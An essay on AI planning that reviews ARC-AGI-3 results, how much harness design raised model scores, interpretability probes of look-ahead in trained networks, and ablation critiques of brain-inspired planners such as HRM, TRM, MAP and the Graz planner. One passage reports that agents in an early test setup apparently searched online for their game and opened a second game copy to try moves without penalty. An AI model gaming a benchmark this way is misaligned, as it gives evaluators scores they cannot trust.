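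But following a known recipe for hundreds of moves tests careful execution more than planning. Later in 2025, a team at Cognizant had small OpenAI models complete the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The team had fresh copies of the model vote on each move. The prompt included the rule for choosing the next move, so the result shows that outside software can remove a model's errors, but not that the model could have found the rule.

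### Games that leave the rules out

All of these tests gave the model the rules of a world in words and asked it to work out the consequences. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, the player also has to discover the rules. The foundation explains the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, which changes only when the player acts. The player can press a few keys, undo an action or click on a cell, but nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, and rely on basic ideas such as solid objects, symmetry and gravity. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

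The score measures how few actions a player needs. For each completed level it is (h/a)², where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Beating the baseline earns a small, capped bonus. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1, 2, 3 and so on. In a game with six levels the weights add up to 21, so an agent that matches the baseline on four levels and then gets stuck scores 10/21, or 48%. If it took twice as many actions as the baseline on those four levels, it would score 12%. The final score is the average across all games.

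The baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom the ARC Prize Foundation tested in person in San Francisco. According to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, each person had one attempt at each game, with no instructions, and usually about ten people tried each game. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The foundation first used the second-best player, but found that one lucky run could set the standard.

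A score of 100% is therefore harder to reach than "human level" suggests. The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which means that at least two people finished each one. On the 25 public games, players finished the whole game in 145 of 342 recorded attempts, or 42%. One game had a 100% completion rate, while only 2 of 12 players finished another. The median for each level also excludes people who got stuck on it, which makes the baseline more demanding. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

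### From under 1% to 100% in nine months

In March 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. These official scores come from 55 "semi-private" games, which the foundation keeps off the web and made harder than the public ones. The later GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* draws on a staff review of 160 recordings of the two models playing. Most often, a model correctly recorded what a key did but failed to infer a rule for the whole game. In one game Opus recorded that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but never combined the two to paint the target pattern. The models also mistook new games for old ones, such as Breakout. Opus won the first level of one game with a wrong idea of what clicking did, kept that idea in the second level, and never recovered.

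These were mostly failures to learn a world model. A system that searches perfectly using the wrong rules will still lose, so a low score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't by itself show that a model can't plan.

GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. This puzzled researchers at OpenAI because the same model had finished a Pokémon game, so they examined the harness. Reasoning models write private reasoning before each answer. The foundation's standard harness discarded that reasoning after every action and kept only the visible replies and the record of play. Once this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part, so Sol had to work the game out again at each move. When OpenAI kept the private reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting it off, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much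 text. Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% in July, which The Decoder reported as four times the previous record.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out in September. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the "provider adapter", a harness that keeps the model's private reasoning and compacts it as OpenAI had proposed. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. In one set of runs with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

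By December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% without it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best result in the standard harness, 81.2%.

Entrants to the foundation's 2026 competition had far less computing power because their systems had to run offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. It had already taken first place at the June stage with a small open model that played by writing and running Python. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which ran an open-weight Chinese model on a single graphics card for nine hours and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard.

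### How the systems play

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that is a language model able to write and run programs. The agent tries some actions in a game and stores every frame. It then writes a world model, a Python function that takes a game state and an action and returns the next state. A checking program replays all the recorded actions through the function and compares each predicted frame with the real one. If any cell differs, the agent has to revise its code.

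Once the code passes, the agent searches inside it for a sequence of actions that wins the level. Another program then plays the sequence in the real game one action at a time, compares each new frame with the prediction, and stops at the first mismatch. Between attempts, the harness prompts the agent to simplify its code by replacing special cases with general rules, because a simple rule that fits a few observations is more likely to hold on the next level. GPT-5.5 scored 58% on the public games this way. Its official score was 0.43%, measured on the harder games in the standard harness.

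Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, used much the same method. Their 99% is somewhat inflated because they used a stronger model to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several other systems at 99% or 100% on the public games, all reported by their makers. The public games are also easier to cheat on. In an early version of Rodionov's setup, one agent appears to have found material about its game online, and another seems to have opened a second copy of the game to try out moves without penalty. Rodionov blocked both and discarded the old scores.

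GPT-6 Astra did something similar in the official test, where it could not run code. It kept notes in a shorthand it invented as it went. An entry such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" lists three changes, in order, to the mechanisms coloured 8 and 10. Other notes recorded object positions and where to click. In a separate trial where it could run programs, it built a small library for a maze game with guards, starting with a route-finder and then adding modules for combat and for predicting patrols, and a script that checked its predictions against what happened.

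Written notes don't always reflect how a model reached its choice, but these results make it hard to doubt that the notes contributed. The foundation rejected any level that random play would win more than once in 10,000 tries, so a system can't finish dozens of unfamiliar games in half the usual number of actions by trial and error.

The models may have practised on similar games. The foundation believes that this happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks, partly because Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmarks' number code for colours when nothing in the prompt had mentioned it. A laboratory could generate millions of imitation games, and practising on them would teach a model useful habits, such as trying each key once and writing down what changes. Some of Astra's score may come from such habits. The practice would not teach a model the rules of the semi-private games, which the foundation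 designed to have little in common with the public ones. Many of the human testers had presumably played video games before, too.

### Planning inside trained networks

Programs and notes are visible, but they don't show how much planning a network does internally. Researchers have found some internal planning in smaller networks by reading the networks' activity and then changing it.

In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network's training was model-free, and its designers at DeepMind had given it neither a world model nor a search procedure. Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from the network's activity which way it would later push a box from each square. The probes could predict the pushes well in advance.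 The predicted routes grew square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and changed when a route turned out to be blocked. When the researchers wrote a different route into the activity, the network tended to follow it. The network also solved more levels with extra time to compute before its first move.

Changing the network's activity matters because a probe alone might detect a by-product that has no effect on behaviour. The study also shows that "model-free" describes a network's training, and not necessarily how it chooses actions. After model-free training on many puzzles, this network worked out consequences before acting.

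In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues tested the network in Leela Chess Zero without the search program it normally works with. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a probe could read off the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Altering the activity at the square where that future move would land disrupted the network's choice of its present move unusually strongly. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a shorter kind of look-ahead in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When it wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", activity representing "rabbit" appeared before it began the second line. Suppressing that activity made the model end the second line with "habit" instead.

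In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals in an environment must have learned a model of that environment, and that one can recover the model from the agent's choices. The proof assumes that the agent can see the full state of the environment, and it doesn't cover agents that optimize only for the next step. It also doesn't establish whether the agent uses the model to search when it chooses, as a planner would.

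The look-ahead researchers have found within a network is short, a couple of chess turns or one line of verse. This fits Byrnes's argument about a transformer's fixed number of layers. A network can get around much of that limit by writing out its working, but only if it can still read that working at the next step.

### Whether the harness does the planning

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objects to crediting the model with Astra's 99.9% score, because the same weights scored 37 points lower in the standard harness. If an engineer can add 37 points without changing the network, the planning may not happen in the network.

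Whether a deep network can plan depends on the harness. The provider adapter passes the model's own working from one move to the next, summarising it when it gets long, but adds no rules, strategies or search procedure. Without the adapter, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning its testers allowed. With it, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting. Keeping earlier conclusions seems to have mattered more than thinking longer about each move.

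Changing the network while keeping the harness the same also makes a large difference. With the same two features, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games in July, while Astra scored over 98% on the harder ones at most settings. If the adapter were doing the planning for Astra, it would have done the planning for Sol too.

Other harnesses supply more help. The Python-writing agent described above was given templates, checking programs and instructions to simplify, all of which reflect a person's idea of how to tackle such games. *ARC-AGI-3* gives this human input as the foundation's reason for keeping specialised harnesses off the official leaderboard. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at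 0% on another. The foundation concluded that scores obtained with such a harness measure its designer's insight into particular games.

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, measured how much these additions contribute. Four versions of the agent played the 25 public games. The first kept its theory of the game in plain text, although it could still write small scripts. The second had to maintain the theory as a working program. The third also had to simplify the program regularly, and the fourth also had the checking tools. Each version ran on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at two levels of reasoning effort.

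| Model and effort | Text only | Program | + simplifying | + checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Within each row, the four versions' scores differ by 5 to 14 points, while their average rises from 34 in the top row to 73 in the bottom row. The version with every tool always scored highest but used two to three times as much compute as the text-only version, and having to maintain a program slightly lowered GPT-5.5's scores. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the text-only version finished every level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Each version played each game only once per setting, and scores on a single game can vary widely. In one GPT-5.5 run at extra-high effort,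 the version with every tool scored 5 on a game where it had scored 86 with less reasoning effort. Still, a stronger network raised the score in every matched comparison, so noise is unlikely to explain the improvement.

So on these games, the harnesses people add matter less as networks improve. The foundation had similarly predicted in its paper that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up in the models companies sell.

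### Who owns the notes

Whether the working a network writes out counts as part of the network is still an open question. If it does, then a deep network has planned better, in games it had not seen, than the median person who completed each level, and the claim that deep networks can't plan at all is false. There is a good argument that it does, because training shapes how a reasoning model writes its working and how it uses that working afterwards. The text does the same job as the internal activity that the Sokoban network carries from step to step.

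If the notes, the compaction and the Python tools count as an added architecture, then a combined system passed the test and the bare network remains unproven. That would support adding parts to networks, but the parts that have worked so far came from software engineering, so it would support brain-inspired research less than it might seem to. Supporters of that research did say that networks need a memory that outlasts a single step. But OpenAI's engineers kept the models' working because the models were trained that way and the company's products already ran that way, and nobody has traced compaction to a finding about the hippocampus. A notes file resembles the brain's memory only in function.

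A third possibility is that the notes belong to neither and are resources, like a pencil and paper. A fair comparison then depends on what resources the human testers had. They had no notepad and could not run programs, but they kept their memories between moves. The standard harness therefore gives a model less than a person has, and a harness with a Python interpreter gives it more. The adapter is the closest match, though a model's exact record of its working is far better than a person's memory of a ten-minute game.

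I'd put the most weight on the adapter result because, whichever view one takes, a network trained by gradient descent worked out the rules and chose the moves, with help from software that has no obvious basis in neuroscience. Defenders of the brain-inspired approach have a better reply, that these games are too small to test what they mean by planning. The human baselines for the public games total about 17,000 actions, or roughly 700 a game, and every game has a fixed goal and rules with no randomness. McCaleb's complaint was about long-range planning with coherent goals, and 700 moves in such a predictable world is a modest range.

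### Where people are still ahead

Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its testers $115 for a session of about nine games, or roughly $13 a game, plus $5 for each game they finished. Some home-made systems are much cheaper on the public games, including one on the community leaderboard that reports a total of $400, or $16 a game.

People also spend far less time. The median attempt by a person, with a 30-minute limit, took 7.4 minutes, while the median game in Rodionov's second study took 4 hours and 26 minutes. The score doesn't reflect this difference because it is based on the number of actions, not the amount of computation.

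ARC Prize puts the electricity that a tester's brain uses at less than a tenth of a cent per game. Comparing that with the price of an AI service isn't fair, since the price also covers chips, buildings and profit. The competition entry that ran on one graphics card allows a better estimate. A card of that type draws up to 600 watts, so nine hours use at most 5.4 kilowatt-hours, or about 100 watt-hours a game if the run covered 55 games. A brain running at 20 watts for ten minutes uses about 3 watt-hours. The machine therefore uses up to 30 times as much energy, for a score of about 76%. This comparison leaves out the energy used to train the model and to raise and educate the person. A factor of 30 is a real advantage for the brain, though far smaller than the gap people usually have in mind. It supports the claim about efficiency but not the claim about impossibility.

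Lasting learning is a bigger gap, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test it. Frieder's and Rodionov's agents learn a game entirely through text and files, without updating their weights. Rodionov's agents start each game with an empty workspace. A person who has played a game once will usually play it better next month, and may use an idea from it somewhere unexpected. Engineers could keep the files between games so that an agent could look up what it had learned. It is unknown whether accumulated notes can replace changes to the weights over years of varied work, and McCaleb's criticism of current systems remains strongest on this point.

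Long, open-ended work is the hardest to judge, because nobody can score it as neatly as a game. Models have managed very long chains of reasoning when the goal was exact. The ARC Prize organisers point to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. According to Faisal, they think AI can now work through open problems once somebody has formalised them. Running a business or choosing a research question can't be checked in the same way, and the person doing it has to keep deciding what the goal is. The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, partly because the foundation's games have closed rules and fixed goals. It plans to release a fourth benchmark in early 2027, with tasks that require a new idea.

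## What brain-inspired planners have achieved, and which part earned it

The engineers who built the software that helped language models win unfamiliar games did not obviously draw on neuroscience. Other researchers have modeled parts of their planners on the brain. The best-known examples are the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small network with a slow and a fast module; the Modular Agentic Planner, which gives copies of a language model roles based on the prefrontal cortex; and a planner from Graz that imitates the hippocampus. Each beat most or all of the systems its designers compared it with. The evidence on whether the brain-inspired part caused the win is good for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and thin for the other two.

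### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Sapient Intelligence, a research company in Singapore, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June 2025. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) start from the limit that Byrnes pointed out in GPT-3, which is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers. They think the brain avoids this limit in three ways. Higher areas of the cortex do slower, more abstract work than lower ones. Slow and fast areas follow different rhythms, such as theta waves (4–8 cycles a second) and gamma waves (30–100). Feedback connections let the brain rework the same representation many times.

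HRM's two modules are both four-layer transformers. Each has its own state, a set of numbers that it updates as it works. HRM solves a puzzle like this:

1. An input layer turns the puzzle into numbers.
2. The fast module updates its state twice, each time using the puzzle, its own last state and the slow module's state.
3. The slow module updates its state once, using the fast module's result. This changes the fast module's starting conditions, which keeps it from settling on one result and making no further progress.
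4. After two rounds of this, an output layer reads an answer from the slow module's state.
5. HRM estimates whether to stop. If it continues, it repeats the whole procedure from where it left off, for up to 16 passes.

HRM has only 27 million weights, but it can pass a puzzle through 384 layers (4 layers × 3 updates × 2 rounds × 16 passes).

Training corrects HRM after every pass, not only at the end. Each correction reaches back through only the last update of each module, a shortcut called the one-step gradient. Wang and colleagues defend it on mathematical grounds and by arguing that the brain probably doesn't store a full record of its past activity to learn from.

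HRM borrows loosely from the brain. Its fast module updates only twice as often as its slow one, while the brain's gamma waves are roughly ten times as fast as its theta waves. Wang and colleagues call the modules "conceptual abstractions" that don't correspond to particular brain rhythms.

Wang and colleagues tested HRM on ARC-AGI-1, a much older relative of the ARC-AGI-3 games. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and asks for the missing "after" grid of another pair. HRM solved 40.3% of the public puzzles (usually quoted as 41%) within two tries, while OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger model, solved 34.5%. After training on 1,000 examples, HRM also solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudokus and found the shortest path through 74.5% of large mazes. The language models solved none of the Sudokus or mazes. A plain transformer of HRM's size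 scored 21% on ARC-AGI-1 and zero on the Sudokus and mazes. The "nearly perfect" Sudoku accuracy in the paper's summary came from training on 3.8 million puzzles.

### What happened when others took HRM apart

About ten weeks later, the ARC Prize Foundation published its own tests in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on 120 hidden puzzles from the harder ARC-AGI-2. The foundation called the first score impressive for such a small model. It also took that score as evidence that HRM had not simply overfitted the public puzzles, because overfitting might have cut its score to 10% or less. It didn't count the 2% as meaningful progress.

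The foundation then replaced both modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of HRM's training procedure. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM. When both made a single pass, they scored about the same. HRM did better with more passes, but it also used more computation than the transformer, which may explain part of the difference.

The number of passes mattered much more. Going from one pass to two in training added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. A version trained with up to 16 passes did over 15 points better than one trained with a single pass, even when both had to answer after one pass. So on these puzzles the extra passes help mainly by improving what the network learns, and less by letting it compute longer on each puzzle.

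This also explains why the transformer in the original paper did so badly. Wang and colleagues compared HRM with a transformer that lacked the two modules and the repeated passes with learned stopping. HRM scored nearly twice as high, but the comparison doesn't show which part made the difference.

HRM trains on the example pairs of the puzzles it will be tested on, but not on the test answers. Each puzzle has a code, and at test time HRM receives that code and the new grid without the examples. The puzzle's rule must already be stored in its weights, so HRM can't be used on a puzzle it hasn't trained on. When ARC Prize left out 560 other training puzzles and trained HRM only on the examples from the 400 test puzzles, the model still scored 31%. Most of its performance therefore came from learning those particular puzzles rather than from skills learned on others.

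HRM's designers told the foundation that replacing the codes with examples would be a complex engineering job. They said that examples had worked well in earlier versions on larger datasets of this type, but that codes worked much better on the small ARC set. The foundation didn't test this. If the designers are right, they used codes because data was scarce, but HRM still can't work out the rule of an unfamiliar puzzle from its examples, as a person does.

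In a critique from MIT, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed the slow module from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and gave the fast module eight layers instead of four. The result solved about as many of the hard Sudokus as the original. They also found that HRM's published code ran every pass during tests, regardless of the network's stopping signal. When they let the signal stop the network, accuracy on the Sudokus rose from 55% to above 90%, with or without the slow module. HRM had apparently been solving some puzzles and then replacing the correct answers with wrong ones in later passes.

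Someone who had read only the engineering literature could have built HRM's loop of repeated passes. The Universal Transformer, which researchers at Google and the University of Amsterdam published in 2018, already ran the same layers repeatedly and learned when to stop. Ge and colleagues also show that HRM's training closely resembles that of image generators that turn noise into a picture step by step. The loop could still be counted as borrowed from the brain, since feedback is one of the three brain principles. Wang and colleagues also link the correction after each pass to brain rhythms that regulate when learning happens, and the stopping rule to the psychological distinction between fast and slow thinking.

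Wang and colleagues also found a resemblance to the cortex that they hadn't built in. They measured how many independent directions each module's state varied in as HRM solved Sudokus, using the participation ratio (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. A state that varies equally in 90 directions has a ratio of 90. The slow module's ratio was about 90 and the fast module's about 30. In the mouse cortex, high areas exceed low ones by a similar factor, about 2.25. Both modules had ratios of about 41 before training, so the difference came from learning. Wang and colleagues say that this evidence is only correlational and doesn't show that the difference helps HRM solve anything. A simpler explanation may be that HRM reads its answer from the slow state, which has to hold a different finished grid for every Sudoku and so might vary in more directions whether or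 not it resembles a cortex.

### Dropping the biology

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, October 2025) presented the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which keeps HRM's repeated passes but drops its biological justification. TRM replaces HRM's two four-layer networks with one two-layer network. Jolicoeur-Martineau describes the two states in ordinary terms, as the current answer and the intermediate reasoning. The network updates the reasoning six times, uses it to revise the answer once, and repeats.

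TRM, with at most 7 million weights, scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. HRM scored 40.3% and 5.0% on the same public puzzles. TRM also solved 85.3% of the mazes. To find out which changes helped, Jolicoeur-Martineau reversed some of them one at a time and retrained the model on the hard Sudokus.

| Version | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with separate fast and slow networks | 82.4% |
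| TRM with HRM's one-step gradient | 56.5% |
| TRM with one state | 71.9% |
| TRM with seven states | 77.6% |

The one-step gradient hurt performance the most, and putting it back into TRM removed nearly all of TRM's improvement. It was also the HRM feature with the most specific biological argument behind it, which is that a brain may have to learn without a full record of its recent activity. That constraint doesn't apply to a graphics card with enough memory. Using separate networks for the two speeds did slightly worse than sharing one, despite having twice as many weights. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that larger networks generally did worse on this task, probably because they memorised the 1,000 training puzzles, so separate networks might do less harm with more data.

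The result for a single state is better news for HRM's designers. TRM needs two states that it updates at different rates, and it loses over 15 points without them. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, looked into why. They built a network with a single state, but each number in that state changes at its own speed:

s ← (1 − a)·s + a·(new output)

A number with a = 1 keeps only the latest output, while one with a = 1/49 keeps 98% of its old value at each step and so averages over many steps. The network reads its answer from the half of the numbers that change more slowly.

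When every number had a = 1, the network solved 99.3% of its training Sudokus but only 55.0% of new ones. It solved 81.9% of new ones with a single slower speed for all the numbers, and 91.2% with a range of speeds. The last two versions have the same size and training, so the 9-point gain comes from the range of speeds. This is the best evidence in this line of research that a feature found in the brain improves a small network.

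The experiment supports a narrower claim than HRM's designers made. The gain comes because the slow numbers make it harder for the network to memorise its training puzzles. The experiment gives no evidence that the slow part makes a plan and the fast part carries it out. Glass and colleagues ran this comparison only on Sudokus, with two training runs for each version. They trace the technique to older recurrent networks designed to run at several speeds.

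Other studies disagree about whether the hierarchy matters. Glass and colleagues list several that found it unnecessary, and one on language modelling in which a two-speed network beat a flat one. They also report that the Universal Reasoning Model, a plain transformer in a loop, scored 53.8% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Both scores are higher than those of HRM and TRM. The Universal Reasoning Model had four layers to TRM's two and trained for twice as long, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result shows that a small looped network can score this high without a slow module.

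Random variation between training runs and differences in data preparation can also change scores as much as the effects under discussion. When Glass and colleagues trained TRM twice on the Sudokus with different random starting points, the final scores were 70.0% and 84.6%, though the best scores during the two runs were within a point of each other. They also found a flaw in TRM's code, which made extra training mazes by rotating or flipping a maze together with its solution, even when the rule for choosing among equally short paths would pick a different path in the new maze. On mazes, TRM scored 84.6% without any extra training mazes and 94.5% with correct ones. A five-point difference between two designs, measured once, is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

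### The Modular Agentic Planner

Taylor Webb, Shanka Subhra Mondal and Momennejad published the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP) in *Nature Communications* in 2025. MAP organises calls to an existing language model, whereas HRM is a network trained from scratch. After the failures Momennejad had found in CogEval, the team thought that a model like GPT-4 could often do the separate jobs that planning requires but failed to coordinate them. They based MAP's division of the work on the prefrontal cortex and nearby areas.

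When MAP works on the Tower of Hanoi, one copy of the model breaks the problem into subgoals, such as getting the largest disc onto the last peg. A second copy, the Actor, suggests moves. A third, the Monitor, checks each move against the rules and sends illegal ones back with an explanation. A fourth predicts the position after each legal move, and a fifth rates how promising that position is. MAP looks a couple of moves ahead this way and plays the best first move. A sixth copy, the Orchestrator, decides when MAP has reached a subgoal. Webb and colleagues match the Monitor to the anterior cingulate cortex, prediction and evaluation to the orbitofrontal cortex, and subgoals and orchestration to the front of the prefrontal cortex.

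MAP solved about 74% of three-disc problems, compared with 11% for GPT-4 alone and 46% for GPT-4 with worked examples in its prompt. It also solved some four-disc problems, while the alternatives solved almost none. MAP did better than GPT-4 at finding routes through graphs, including when a reward moved or a connection changed, and on problems from PlanBench. It outscored other prompting methods, such as having several copies of the model debate. MAP makes many more calls to the model than a single answer does, so part of the gain comes from the extra computation.

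The team removed parts of MAP in turn. The Monitor mattered most, since removing it raised the share of proposed moves that broke the rules from zero to 31%. Removing the look-ahead or the subgoals also lowered the number of problems solved. These are good ablations, and they show that the division of labour helped GPT-4, but not that the idea had to come from the brain.

A textbook planner from reinforcement learning has nearly the same parts: a policy that suggests actions, a world model that predicts their results, a value function that rates the resulting situations, and a search that combines them. Hierarchical versions add subgoals and a rule for deciding when each one is finished. Game programmers routinely block illegal moves. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver set subgoals for the Tower of Hanoi around 1960. In a preprint of their paper, Webb and colleagues credit both cognitive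 neuroscience and reinforcement learning with the list of parts.

The Monitor is the part of MAP most closely tied to neuroscience, but even its match is weak. In the standard theory of conflict monitoring, the anterior cingulate cortex detects competition between possible responses and signals the need for more careful control. MAP's Monitor checks a move against a list of rules, which a few lines of ordinary code could do without errors. A Monitor closer to the theory would detect when two of the Actor's possible moves were in close competition and make MAP search further at that point. If that version beat one that spread the same amount of computation evenly across all moves, there would be stronger evidence that neuroscience contributed to the result.

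It's also doubtful that MAP would help newer models much, at least on the original problems, because reasoning models have since solved much longer versions of the Tower of Hanoi and nearly all of PlanBench's ordinary Blocksworld problems without added modules. The principle of checking each step may remain useful for longer. The Cognizant team uses a similar kind of error control, voting on each move, without reference to the cingulate cortex. To find out how much MAP's design still contributes, researchers would have to run it with a current model on problems that the model fails alone, and compare it with the same model given the same amount of computation.

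### The planner from Graz

Wolfgang Maass's group at Graz University of Technology, working with researchers in Beijing and Rome, moved furthest from deep learning. Their paper, *Neural sampling from cognitive maps enables goal-directed imagination and planning* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), combines three ideas from neuroscience. The first is the cognitive map, a record of how places or situations connect, which rats seem to keep in the hippocampus. The second is random sampling, based on the finding that a resting rat's brain cells replay different routes to the same goal at different times. The third is compositional coding, which represents a new situation as a new combination of familiar parts.

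The planner represents each situation as a point s, a list of numbers, and each action as a shift from one point to another. As it explores, it predicts where an action will take it, compares the prediction with the actual result, and adjusts the points and shifts to reduce the error. It also learns a table W for looking up which action causes a given shift. Each adjustment uses only information available at the connection being changed, so the planner needs no backpropagation.

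To plan, it compares the goal s* with its present position s and scores every action:

u = W(s* − s)

An action gets a high score if its shift points towards the goal. The planner rules out impossible actions, adds a little random noise to the scores and picks the action with the highest score. It then moves its imagined position by that action's shift and repeats the process. Each run produces one imagined route, and the noise makes the routes differ, so 40 runs give a range of routes to choose from.

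Suppose the map is a street grid, and the goal is three blocks east and one block north. The difference is (3, 1), so going east scores 3, north 1, south −1 and west −3, and the planner goes east. After two steps the difference is (1, 1), so east and north tie and the choice depends on the noise. If the destination changes, the scores change at once, so the planner adapts on its first move without retraining, like a goal-directed animal and unlike a learner with only stored action values.

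This method is weak when the planner has to move away from the goal first. If a U-shaped wall blocks the way east, the scores keep favouring east, and only noise can get the planner out. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that such obstacles can require a high level of noise, which may make the planner less stable.

The team tested the planner in three settings. In a simulated arena, it produced varied routes to a goal that closely resembled those recorded from rats, and the routes could cross a quarter of the arena that it had never explored. This result supports the planner as a model of the brain, but it is weaker evidence of the planner's skill, because the team wrote the map for this test as a formula based on grid cells (neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations) and added the forces that push routes away from walls.

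In the second test, the planner had to find the five shortest routes between two points in random networks of 32 to 160 points. Three conventional search algorithms always found the best routes. The planner's routes were close to the best in small networks and somewhat worse in larger ones, but it visited far fewer points before proposing its first route and needed no extra time when the goal changed. However, it had already learned the network from 1,000 random walks, while the conventional algorithms started each search from scratch. A fairer comparison would be with a method that also prepares in advance, such as a table of the best next step for every pair of points. For the largest network, this table has 160 × 160 = 25,600 entries and gives any next step immediately. The planner's map of the same network uses 5,000 numbers per point, or 800,000 in all, not counting the actions. The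 table is a poor model of a brain and would need rebuilding whenever the network changed, but it shows that quick replanning alone doesn't require a brain-inspired method.

The third test is the most impressive. The planner had to break a black shape on a 10-by-10 grid into blocks of two or three cells each. It learned from 18,000 solved examples made of five blocks and was then tested on 2,000 new shapes made of eight. It solved nearly all of them, even with only a few attempts per shape. It did better than random removal, a version of the planner without noise, a deep reinforcement-learning agent and a standard planning method that samples sequences of actions and refines the best ones, and its advantage was substantial when each method could make fewer than 20 attempts. With no new training, the planner could also reduce a shape to a given remainder or rebuild it into another shape.

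In this test the "map" is the picture itself. Lin and colleagues represented each shape directly by the picture's 100 cells, and the planner learned which cells each of 664 possible moves removes. The planner can easily represent new shapes because every shape is a combination of cells. Compositional coding therefore contributes to the result, but the designers supplied it rather than having the planner learn it.

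They also supplied a rule about which blocks to remove first. The planner gives each remaining cell a score equal to its number of empty neighbours, and scores a block by adding up the scores of the cells it covers. Take a row of five cells. The two end cells have three empty neighbours each, and the others have two. Removing a three-cell bar from one end scores 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, and removing it from the middle scores 6. The end is the right choice, because taking the middle leaves two single cells that no block can cover. With this rule, the planner begins where there are fewest options, as programmers have long done in puzzle solvers. According to Lin and colleagues, the planner performs decently without the rule and substantially better with it.

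So the rule explains some of the planner's success. The reinforcement-learning agent got a list of impossible moves to avoid, but its description doesn't mention a hint about protruding cells. It also learned from a reward for finishing, while the Graz planner learned from solved examples. The easiest informative experiment would be to add the same rule to the random baseline. If random removal with the rule came close to the planner, the cognitive map would have contributed little to the planner's performance on this test. A conventional puzzle solver that backtracks from dead ends would be another useful comparison. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly as the shapes grow, but these shapes cover at most 24 cells.

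The comparison with the noiseless version isolates one of the three brain ideas, noise, and shows that it helped. But the noiseless version makes the same attempt every time, so retrying cannot correct an early mistake. Random variation between attempts is a standard remedy in computer search, and the reinforcement-learning agent had some too.

Lin and colleagues call their method a heuristic and say that programs that take time to search can do better and handle harder tasks. They argue more boldly that planning in new situations doesn't require deep networks, and that their planner would suit low-power chips that learn on the device. TU Graz (2026) suggests robots and autonomous vehicles as long-term uses. The claim about deep networks is true for the shapes, where the designers provided a good representation, but it is untested in settings where a system must first learn from raw images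 what the parts are. The energy saving is a forecast, because the comparisons measured the points visited and the time taken on an ordinary workstation.

### Assigning the credit

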